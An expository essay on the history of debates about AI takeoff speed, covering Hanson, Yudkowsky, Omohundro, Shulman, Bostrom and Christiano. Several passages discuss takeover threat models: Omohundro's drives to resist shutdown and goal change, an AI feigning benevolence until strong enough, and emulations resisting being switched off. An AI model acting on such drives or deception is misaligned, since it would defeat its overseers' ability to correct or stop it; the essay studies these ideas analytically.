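Tyler doubted that progress would jump when the last people left the process. By then, he argued, programs would be writing most of the code and progress would already be fast. But suppose people still do a twentieth of the original work at their old speed, and machines do the rest in almost no time. Progress is then about twenty times as fast as before and cannot get much faster until the people leave. Automating the last twentieth could therefore speed up progress more than automating all the rest. Tyler also argued, more convincingly, that people would probably insist on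 reviewing the code to prevent a takeoff they could not control. The speed would then be partly a matter of choice. He still expected extremely rapid progress and considered it alarming.

### The sceptics in IEEE Spectrum

IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), the special report that included Hanson's article, gave most of its space to doubters. Its introduction treated conscious machines as central to every version of the singularity. This was a poor start, because Good's and Hanson's arguments require only that a machine can do the work, not that it is conscious.

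Several contributors doubted that such AI would arrive within any useful period, or at all. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He listed domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars as predictions that had never come true, and added that processing power was no "pixie dust". The list is a fair warning about confident forecasts, but anyone could make a similar list of inventions that did arrive. His remark about processing power counts against Kurzweil and Moravec more than against Yudkowsky, who thought the missing ingredient was insight.

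Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, thought a singularity was unlikely, at least for a long time, but said he didn't know why he felt that way. He doubted that even machines cleverer than people would match the human body and its hands. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, compared singularities to extraterrestrial life, which "we would have seen" by now, although nobody claimed that a singularity had already happened.

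The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought the singularity might happen someday and would have enormous effects, but probably not in the next couple of centuries. The science writer John Horgan argued that neuroscientists still did not know how the brain encodes information, which is a strong objection to Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain by 2029. *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008), a blog post on the special report, gives another reason to expect a long wait. Evolution used a vast amount of computation to pack useful information into the brain's structure, and AI researchers would somehow have to reproduce the result.

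Jeff Hawkins, who had founded a company to build software modelled on the human neocortex, expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps quite soon, but rejected the idea of a runaway increase in their intelligence. He thought that intelligence came largely from training and experience, which a better algorithm couldn't replace. He also argued that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially and so must end. His argument about training is close to Hanson's about content and bears directly on takeoff speed. His argument about resources is weaker, because AI could far surpass human ability before its growth ended.

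Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also rejected a sudden singularity, telling the 2007 Singularity Summit that it would be "a period, not an event", according to IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*. He wanted to see a machine with the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and said this might take ten years or a hundred. He was not afraid of the result, because he thought people would put the same technology into their own bodies and stay a step ahead.

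In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the story of the singularity simple and wrong, and objected to extending exponential trends to their logical conclusion. Vinge replied in the same issue and conceded that using trends for outright forecasts was "asking for embarrassment". Nordmann's criticism applies to Kurzweil and partly to Hanson. Yudkowsky had also argued that past trends were a poor guide.

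Some commentators questioned how much priority machine intelligence deserved. Eric Hahn, an investor and former chief technology officer of Netscape, found it exciting but thought that better health and education for existing people would achieve far more in the next few decades. Scott Aaronson took a similar view in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that superintelligent AI might exist in a century but did not think this excused anyone from dealing with war, poverty and disease.

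Not all the people the magazine asked were sceptics. John Casti, who built computer simulations of complex human systems, thought the idea was sound and questioned only how long it would take. Gordon Bell of Microsoft basically supported it but had trouble seeing the specific steps, which was also one of Hanson's complaints.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Peter Stone and Sebastian Thrun. Nineteen of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. They were leading AI researchers and included none of the main participants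 in the takeoff debate.

One of the AAAI panel's three groups reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explain why scientists were comfortable.

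The interim report does not give that explanation. The closest it comes to a reason is describing AI as a field of steady progress, which researchers themselves found somewhat disappointing. That is decent evidence that human-level AI was not close in 2009, but it is little help in predicting what would happen afterwards, since Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson all expected the speedup to begin only when machines could do most of the work. Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish different kinds. This was sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the group's confidence that an explosion was unlikely.

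The panel did support research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and it warned that criminals and hostile governments might misuse AI. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency" and had considered the warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

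### The positions side by side

A dash means that the person or panel gave no clear view.

| Speaker | Expected speed | Local or global | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Probably hours to weeks | Local | Depends on whether the AI is Friendly |
| Hanson | A few years, then doublings every week to month | Global | Great wealth, but wages may collapse |
| Kurzweil | About 16 years, from 2029 to 2045 | Global | People merge with machines |
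| Moravec | Human level by 2040, far beyond it by about 2050 | Global | Robots work and people live like retirees |
| Goertzel | Gradual to the level of a bright human, then possibly hard | – | Disaster is not the default |
| Hall | About a decade | Global | Faster minds that people can still understand |
| Tyler | Very rapid, without a sudden jump | – | Economic and political disruption |
| Brooks | Gradual, over generations of machines | Global | People and robots merge |
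| Hawkins | Perhaps quick, but no runaway | – | Machines more intelligent than people |
| Hofstadter | No singularity for at least a couple of centuries | – | Humans no longer the highest form of being |
| Moore and Pinker | No singularity expected | – | – |
| AAAI panel | Explosion unlikely | – | Large benefits and manageable problems |

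## Whether people would survive fast growth

In July 2008, four months before the main exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky, academics who studied many kinds of disaster met in Oxford for a conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants filled in an informal survey about the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers, including these:

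| Cause | At least a million dead | At least a billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Unusually, the median probability given for AI killing a billion people was the same as for AI killing everyone. For war, the first figure was more than seven times the second. The typical participant seems to have thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would leave no survivors.

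The numbers are weak evidence about the risk. Sandberg and Bostrom did not report how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes may worry about them more than most. They also left out blank answers, although some of those may have meant zero. Their question combined the chance that superintelligent AI would exist by 2100 with the chance that it would then kill everyone. A participant who answered 5 percent, and who thought such an AI had a 50 percent chance of existing by then, was implicitly putting the danger from it at about 10 percent. The survey also had no question about takeoff speed, so the case for a link between speed and survival rests only on argument.

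### Vinge's avalanche

In his 2005 talk, Vinge called the singularity the most likely future that was not a catastrophe, but he found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. He expected it to come with no more warning than an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be "beyond any rational planning". He thought it might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as an accidental marketing success, or at the climax of an arms race.

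Vinge still thought bans were futile, so he wanted to encourage research on amplifying human intelligence, which he considered the kind most likely to lead to a soft takeoff. Thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without any thought of a singularity. He admitted amplification might not slow the transition, but he thought amplified researchers would have a better chance of keeping up with events, and that the internet could bring in large numbers of thoughtful people to advise them.

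Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" from evolution, while a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Gannis joked that if people were going to become gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the point about evolution. He thought nobody could ban secret military research on amplifying human intelligence, so he wanted plenty of public research and as many people as possible to benefit from it.

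Vinge gives a good reason to think that people could not control a hard takeoff, but they could still survive one. An event that nobody controls can turn out well, and people can prepare for one in advance, as they do for earthquakes. His remedy, amplification, is also less safe than it looks. In 1998 he thought that it might itself become explosive once it worked.

### Why almost any goal could be dangerous

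Yudkowsky concluded that if nobody can plan during a hard takeoff, people have to plan before it starts. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he wanted a Friendly AI to stay friendly even when it was far beyond human ability. He ruled out safeguards that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail as the AI improved. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

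Yudkowsky's short summary of what a Friendly AI should aim for included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". He expected sceptics to object that an AI might follow such a definition to a terrible result. Their usual example was an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and turns the solar system into computers to do it. Yudkowsky answered that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it knows at once that the result is unfriendly. An AI that fully shared this knowledge would not need a separate rule against every such disaster. But an AI could understand what people would object to and still not care, so its makers would have to shape its goals as well as its knowledge.

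Two months later, in his list of milestones, Yudkowsky wrote that programmers could build the framework for Friendliness into a fairly primitive AI, long before the AI knew enough to give the framework much content. He thought they had to finish it before the AI rewrote itself in machine code or became noticeably creative in thinking about its own design.

By the time of the Overcoming Bias debate, Yudkowsky was putting more emphasis on how easily people misjudge an AI's motives. In a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI was that people decide too early that they understand it. He compared this to old science fiction magazines whose covers show a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found such women attractive and did not consider whether an insect would. He also objected to a proposal to have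 an AI recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then value what it recognises, because a superintelligence with this goal might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a more general reason to worry at a conference on general AI in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that very different goals would give an AI some of the same intermediate aims. With an AI that wants only to win at chess, the argument goes roughly like this:

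1. If someone switches it off, it will win fewer games, so it has a reason to protect itself.
2. If someone changes its goal, it will also win fewer games, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
3. More computers and more energy would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them and use them efficiently.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives. He expected them in almost any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took care to counteract them, though he discussed a few exceptions that would have reason to change their own goals. He therefore thought an AI with a harmless goal could still cause harm.

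The Singularity Institute later combined the two lines of argument. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dismissed the idea of a resentful robot rebellion and thought indifference was the more plausible danger, because people need scarce resources that an AI might want for something else. They wrote that a superintelligent AI could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy without any ill will. Such an AI might also pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop.

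In an example Yudkowsky gave Hanson, an unfriendly AI that alone has advanced nanotechnology might get 10 units of whatever it values by sharing and trading, and 1,000 by taking over the universe. It would obviously take over. If a failed attempt is worth nothing to it, any chance of success above 1 percent makes the attempt better than trade. But if the whole universe were worth only twice as much to it as trade, it would need a chance above 50 percent. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on the AI having a goal that more resources keep helping it achieve. Many goals are like this, and an AI with a modest one might still want spare resources in case something went wrong. Designers might be able to avoid such goals, though, and Omohundro's argument does not rule this out.

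The AI researcher Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour naturally tends towards ethics. This may be true where agents need one another's cooperation, but an AI that could take what it wanted from everyone would lack that reason to behave well.

Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an AI with good goals would try to keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. But an AI might make a million changes to its own code, and it would have to foresee the effect of each one. If each change has a one in a million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one does so is about 63 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent, the chance for each change must be no more than about one in a hundred million.

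None of this depends directly on a fast takeoff. But a hard, local takeoff would be more dangerous, because people would have little time to correct a mistake and no other AI would be strong enough to resist the leading one. Hanson doubted that either condition would hold, so he thought the usual protections of a market economy might continue to work.

### Trade and wages

In his article for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson expected humans to be neither all-powerful gods nor hunted prey. He accepted that machines might be selfish or even malevolent and that wars with them were possible, but pointed out that few differences between people lead to war. Nobody fears that short people will murder tall people in their sleep, he argued, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars mostly happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, so he thought robots well integrated into the economy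 would be unlikely to exterminate anyone.

The comparison fits badly with the rest of the article. Hanson also imagined machines that live entirely in virtual worlds, and others a few millimetres tall, packed by the billion into buildings where most humans could not afford the rent. Such machines might do business with people, but they would be a largely separate population, and Hanson said that separate populations are the kind that go to war.

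He was less reassuring about work. Rich people might still pay for human servants and entertainers, but he thought most human wages could fall too low to live on. He expected the machines to be poor too, because their numbers would grow faster than the economy until a typical wage covered little more than a tiny body, a few watts of power and a network connection.

Anyone who owned land, or a business that built or supplied machines, would meanwhile get richer about as fast as the economy grew. Hanson thought a small part of this wealth would be enough for people to live comfortably. If investments doubled every month, $1,000 would earn another $1,000 in the first month. Someone with no savings and no wage would need help from relatives, charities or the state.

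Owners who spent part of their income would also become poorer relative to those who reinvested everything. Spending a tenth of each month's return would cut a person's share of the world's wealth to about 54 percent of its original size within a year. The person would still be vastly richer than before, but human owners as a group would have less and less influence.

### Whether property would survive

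People in this economy would depend on property instead of work, so much of the argument was about whether the machines would respect it. In comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Shulman argued that the usual selfish reasons for treating outsiders well would disappear. A ruler has a reason to keep people alive if he can tax them or trade with them, but loses it when their labour is worth less than it costs to keep them and someone else could make better use of their resources. Suppose a person's work is worth $1 a day, but the land that feeds them could earn $100 a day as a site for machines. The ruler would gain a little from trading with them, but far more from taking the land. Shulman thought many people would still have altruistic reasons for restraint. He expected most groups with this much power to begin by disarming everyone else, and to kill only to stop others from developing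 the same technology.

Hanson said this sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found it even remotely plausible. Miller, a social scientist, replied "Yes." He imagined ten people on an island with limited food, where a selfish person might live longest by killing the other nine. Hanson pointed out that war was rare and becoming rarer. Miller answered that it was rare because people no longer gained from it, and that among the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, more than a third of men died from warfare.

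Both sides used history carelessly. One side cited the decline of war, but war became rarer while people's skills were a large part of a country's wealth, and cheap emulations would remove that protection. Shulman said that most genocides of the past century had involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. Even if he was right, this doesn't show how often prosperous minorities come to harm, because it leaves out those that lived in peace.

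Shulman developed a better argument in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations". He imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, running on Google's computers. When a new programming language replaces the one they know, copies of another programmer, Bob, can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and Google is about to switch them off. Most other emulations can expect to be switched off eventually too, so the Alices should easily find allies. Shulman thought numbers, skill and access to weapons would matter more in such a conflict than legal ownership.

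He concluded that Hanson's scenario could go wrong in two ways. If emulations resist eviction, they are likely to seize the hardware owners' property. If the emulations' owners can make them accept death on this scale, one group could use the same methods of control to create a loyal workforce and take over the world with it.

Hanson replied that people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive old people, mostly without totalitarian governments. He also suggested ways to prevent revolts. Owners could fit bodies with devices to track and disable them, replace old workers gradually, and train only minds that had not rebelled in simulated tests. Other copies of the same person could own the bodies and do the evicting. If workers demanded a guarantee, they might get to retire in a cheap, slow virtual world.

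Shulman agreed that such methods might work and said this was his point. He asked how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to take over the world. Hanson gave no number, but said that repossessing bodies and checking whether job candidates had a peaceful work history did not come close to producing a totalitarian world.

Hanson was right that the power to evict a debtor differs from the power to command an army, but his list includes much more than eviction. An owner who can test minds in simulated revolts and copy only the obedient ones can choose soldiers the same way.

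Human owners would also be unable to enforce their own rights. Hanson expected fast machine minds to hold the key positions of authority, while slow human committees and regulators lost importance. A one-month court case would seem to last 83 years to an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. Yudkowsky did not believe that emulations smarter, faster and more numerous than people would let people treat them as property for more than a week.

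The best reason to think human property might survive is that machines would own property too. They would need laws to protect it from one another, and might not want to set a precedent by robbing people. But courts have often protected one group's property while letting others take a different group's land. Humans would be safer if the machines could not easily change the law for humans alone, or if they cared about people for other reasons, but economics does not guarantee either.

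### States in a race

Hanson's scenario assumes that companies are free to develop and sell emulations. Shulman thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles than let companies do this, because emulations could put almost everyone out of work and upset the balance of military power. He therefore expected governments to take over any emulation project they discovered. Even a company's chief executive might hesitate to release emulations, because the profits would be worth little if emulations destroyed the economy.

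A state that developed the technology first could use copies of loyal experts to run its weapons, watch its population and improve the technology further. Shulman thought the copies might do billions of years' worth of skilled work within days and then be ready to extend their control to the rest of the planet.

Miller expected governments to spend trillions of dollars as soon as cheap emulations were clearly on the way. He thought the American and Chinese militaries might face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both slowed down for safety, but each would gain by rushing, no matter what the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to compete and the Americans could be careful. He doubted this would happen, given China's growth rate.

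A simple example shows when Miller is right. Suppose that two countries are equally likely to win if they take equal care, but that one can be sure of beating a careful rival by cutting corners. Cutting corners carries a 30 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone. Victory is worth 100 points and disaster is worth 0. The points each country can expect depend on how it would feel about losing to its rival:

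| Own choice | Rival is careful, losing is worth 0 | Rival cuts corners, losing is worth 0 | Rival is careful, losing is worth 60 | Rival cuts corners, losing is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | 0 | 80 | 42 |
| Cut corners | 70 | 35 | 70 | 56 |

In Miller's dilemma, losing is as bad as extinction, so each country scores higher by cutting corners whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both were careful. If losing is bad but bearable, a country does best to be careful unless it expects its rival to cut corners.

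Hanson made the same point without numbers in "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that people can describe any new technology as a race against an enemy who must not win, and that a total war exists "exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Careless talk about such a war could therefore help start one. He also thought governments chose technological races badly and overestimated the benefit of being first. He wanted the companies that developed emulations to seek ordinary profits and come to depend on one another, but he accepted that people should stay alert to evidence that a powerful group really did see the technology as a war.

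Yudkowsky replied that talk had little to do with it. He described three possible kinds of technology:

- Progress is smooth, and nobody gets far ahead even if nobody shares.
- Progress is steeper, and one competitor will dominate unless they share.
- Progress has cliffs, and one more discovery can give somebody the option of taking over, however much they have shared.

He thought prophecies could be self-fulfilling only in the middle case, where he put nanotechnology. He put AI in the third group. Even with a cliff, expectations affect how much care people take. In the example above, only one country wins, but both can still be careful if losing is bearable and they trust each other.

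Yudkowsky had also tried to make losing the race to build AI more bearable. Under his proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, rather than on its makers' politics. He argued that projects with this aim would cooperate more easily than one project dedicated to libertarianism and another to social democracy. Each side would have much less reason to cut corners if it believed that the other's AI would serve everyone.

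Shulman wanted either treaties backed by inspection or a leading developer whose motives others could trust, and he preferred treaties. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how far the history of nuclear weapons was a useful guide. Shulman (2011) listed three important differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A small lead in AI research might produce an enormous military advantage, the research could cause a catastrophe by accident, and countries would find it harder to check compliance with a treaty. The first two differences make an agreement more valuable, but the potential military advantage also makes cheating more tempting, and the difficulty of checking compliance makes it easier.

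Shulman later co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of a race in which teams can sacrifice safety to improve their chance of finishing first. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New Paper*, danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to one another, or when they know more about one another's progress. Treaty inspections could therefore make a race more dangerous by revealing that it is close, unless the treaty also limits what the teams may do next.

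Researchers still discuss the same problems. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed a treaty under which an international body would ban large-scale AI training and monitor compliance, but admitted that it would be hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considered whether the greatest risk is the race itself or the uncertain period before anyone has general AI.

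### One decision-maker or many

A treaty strong enough to stop every race would itself put a single authority over the world's most important technology. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-maker at the top, which need not be a dictator or an AI. Yudkowsky's examples included a federal world government with its own army, and an "operating system" for the galaxy that the population could control by an 80 percent vote.

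Yudkowsky thought a world without some global authority would obviously be worse. If many powerful minds could attack one another, they would have to spend much of their wealth on defence. They might also race to use up the resources of space, with the fastest colonisers replacing everyone else, as Hanson had described in an essay on burning the "cosmic commons". Nobody could stop a sadist from torturing huge numbers of simulated minds in a distant star system. Yudkowsky therefore wanted certain rules to hold everywhere. If a hard takeoff turned out to be impossible, he would try to establish them through a constitution among emulations.

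Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind they got, but he worried about how they would get it. Telling the world that one is building an AI to take it over "sounds to me like a declaration of total war", he wrote. Yudkowsky replied that anyone fighting a total war should at some point "at least stab someone in the throat". He said that he was writing a computer program, and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket.

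Hanson compared an AI project taking over to a person stepping on an ant. The ant might consider this war even if the person doesn't. But if the ant is more dangerous than it looks, a person who announces the plan could get badly hurt. An AI project that overestimates its power could similarly provoke a serious conflict and still fail to take over.

This objection is strong against a project that tries to create a singleton alone, but weaker against a world government that countries join by agreement. Yudkowsky also said little about how to correct a singleton that turned out badly. Several respondents to the Oxford survey listed a totalitarian world government as a catastrophic risk in its own right.

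Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do if he came to believe in sudden, local jumps in ability. Hanson first said that he would fight if he knew he was in a total war, then added that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition. They therefore disagreed about what to do largely because they disagreed about how a takeoff would happen.

### Whether slower growth would be safe

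Near the end of the discussion of emulations, Yudkowsky joked that a sufficiently slow foom would look like an investment opportunity. Hanson agreed, and concluded that most fooms might be slow and "not require friendliness". Slowness is not enough to show that an AI would be safe. Slow growth gives people time to react, but it does not change the AI's goals.

The growth Hanson expected was still fast by political standards. If the economy doubled every month and a legislature took two years to pass a law, the economy would grow nearly 17 million-fold in that time. Vinge's complaint that nobody could plan during a hard takeoff would apply almost as well to Hanson's global one. But in Hanson's scenario no single project would control everything, so one project's mistakes would be less likely to determine the outcome for everyone.

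A takeoff that lasted decades would help more. In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson asked whether an AI's creators could slow its growth as it approached the human level and see what it wanted, and whether fast emulations could manage it. Both ideas are sensible, but an AI that was only pretending to be benevolent might pass every test during those years. Other AIs might be less patient and try to take over even with a small chance of success. That could lead to a series of failed attempts while people could still defeat them, and each would be a warning that people might not get in a hard takeoff.

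People could also lose control gradually without any attack. Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, mentions the possibility that humanity might fade into the background as kings and nobles did in the modern era. Many British aristocrats kept their estates for generations after factory owners had overtaken them, while Russia's nobles lost theirs in the revolution of 1917. Neither country's economy had ever come close to the growth rate Hanson expected.

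## How later takeoff models took over the 2008 arguments

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their Jane Street debate on 29 June 2011 and limited it to locality. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers and industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience began with 45 votes for and 40 against and ended with 32 for and 33 against, so twenty fewer people took a side. Hanson counted the result as a win, though he added that contrarians usually win such debates.

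In Yudkowsky's scenario, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team adds a few insights of its own to published ones and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten major insights into intelligence were still missing, and probably fewer than a hundred. His evidence included the size of the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk, and has only some 30,000 genes for the whole body. He concluded that the brain probably didn't depend on a thousand deep principles. The genome's size is a good reason to think a general learner can have a compact design, but it doesn't show how much the learner must be taught before it is useful. Hanson said that people with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to the rest of humanity, which has accumulated so much more.

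Yudkowsky also argued that the abilities of separate minds don't simply add up. Four chimpanzees together have about as much brain as one person, but they can't compete with that person. He therefore thought one very large artificial mind might outdo billions of people who can only talk to one another. If so, Hanson's comparison of a single project with the whole world economy understates what the project could do. But the project would first have to know how to turn more hardware into a better mind. Afterwards Hanson reduced the dispute to how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights were. Nobody could count those insights, and later modelers mostly asked how much improvement a given amount of research produces.

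### Sandberg's equations and Chalmers's premises

For *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg looked for usable equations. He found many models of growing economies, populations and knowledge, but "a notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion. His firmest result, which agreed with Moravec's, was that growth in the equation d*y*/d*t* = *y*ᵖ can become radical once *p* is even slightly above 1.

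Economists had often avoided such equations. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, for example, rejected every *p* above 1 because knowledge can't become infinite in a finite time. Sandberg answered that a model can describe growth well for a long time and stop applying before growth becomes infinite. He was right, but that also means the equation can't show how far real growth would follow the curve.

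One of the models dates from 1985, long before the 2008 debate. In it, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff assumed that machines would join the community of computer scientists once they could match people, and that computing would improve faster as the community grew. If human researchers alone double the computing power per dollar every four years, and a year's spending at first buys as much machine talent as the whole human community, growth becomes infinite in less than five years. With a hundredth of that spending, it takes about 21 years. The delay is so short because the model has no diminishing returns, so doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which computing improves.

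Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, restated Good's argument for philosophers. He used "AI" for machines of at least human level, "AI+" for machines beyond the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises, and each holds only if nothing such as a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes:

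1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone who expects a soft, global takeoff can accept all three premises. He kept Good's conclusion but left out most of what Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th improvement brings intelligence to more than 100 times its starting level. Chalmers accepted that the thesis could fail if each gain were half the previous one. A first gain of 10 percent would then never lead to a total gain of more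 than about 21 percent.

He also noticed that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. For any scale on which it works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He suggested replacing intelligence with a particular ability, such as programming, that helps a system build others with more of the same ability. This improved on the 2008 arguments because people can test how well a machine programs.

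### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the central question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". When a mind spends its thinking on building larger, faster or better-designed minds, how much more thinking does it get back? He used the chain-reaction number *k* to describe three possible answers:

- **Fizzle, with *k* below one.** Each further gain needs exponentially more work. Suppose that a million units of work produce a gain equal to the natural logarithm of a million, or about 14 units. Adding those 14 units to the original work raises the next gain by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit.
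- **Combustion, with *k* slightly above one.** The world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they earn, and it grows roughly exponentially. One AI adds little to the work of billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually as AIs become cheaper and more common. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- **Explosion, with *k* well above one.** An AI reinvests its gains quickly and soon leaves people behind.

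The explosion Yudkowsky described also required *k* to be above one for "prompt" reinvestment. In a reactor, some neutrons appear immediately and others after a delay. Rewriting software or renting more computers is like the prompt neutrons, and building a chip factory is like the delayed ones. An AI whose gains depend on new factories might have a *k* above one and still take years to pull ahead.

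Yudkowsky still expected an explosion. In 2008 he had compared the middle case, between a fizzle and an explosion, to a narrow keyhole, but he now gave it an argument and a scenario. He also accepted that a global population of AIs might pass the threshold together. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it. The history of chess programs shows how hard this is. Exponentially more computing power had produced only steady gains in playing strength, which suggests a fizzle, but chess software had recently improved much faster than the hardware. Yudkowsky left the shape of the curve as an open problem.

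### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, put the question into one line, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom used "optimization power" to mean the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, adjusted for quality. The term comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, where it meant how unlikely a result would be by chance. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In these terms, Hanson's claim that easy gains come first means that recalcitrance rises.

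In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold just before 18 months and becomes infinite at 18. Three assumptions reproduce these figures. People and the AI contribute equally at first, the AI's contribution then grows with its intelligence, and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. The last assumption matters most. If the starting speed stays the same and only recalcitrance changes, the results are:

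| Recalcitrance, as intelligence grows | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

The first doubling looks fairly similar in all three cases, so early progress would reveal little about what comes later.

Bostrom therefore needed reasons to expect low recalcitrance. He suggested that people could quickly improve the first working brain emulation, and that an AI trained on a small collection of text could then read the whole Library of Congress. Both gains are plausible, but people can make each of them only once. Developers would also probably have already used much of the available text to get the AI to human level. Bostrom thought a takeoff would very likely be either fast (minutes to days) or moderate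 (months to years), a range that includes some soft takeoffs.

### How "slow" came to mean fast

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, adopted Hanson's side of the argument, but he left out brain emulations and defined the speed of a takeoff by its effect on the economy. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread across many. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and he considered a slow takeoff more likely. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he repeated the definition and admitted that he didn't really understand the opposing view.

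Output that doubles in four years grows by 19 percent a year, more than six times as fast as today. Suppose growth starts at 3 percent and the rate then doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 percent. This economy passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, although within six years it goes from ordinary growth to nearly tripling in a single year. If the rate quadruples every year instead, to 12, 48 and 192 percent, the takeoff is fast, because output grows by only about 76 percent in the four years before it first doubles within a year.

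By this standard, Hanson's 2008 scenario could count as fast, since he allowed only about three years between the first unusual growth and an economy that doubles within a year. Many people who hear "slow takeoff" imagine something much more gradual than either scenario.

Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner, because useful but weaker systems come before a superintelligence. Yudkowsky later called this framing disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later. Both can be right, because Christiano measured time back from superintelligence and Yudkowsky measured it forward from the present.

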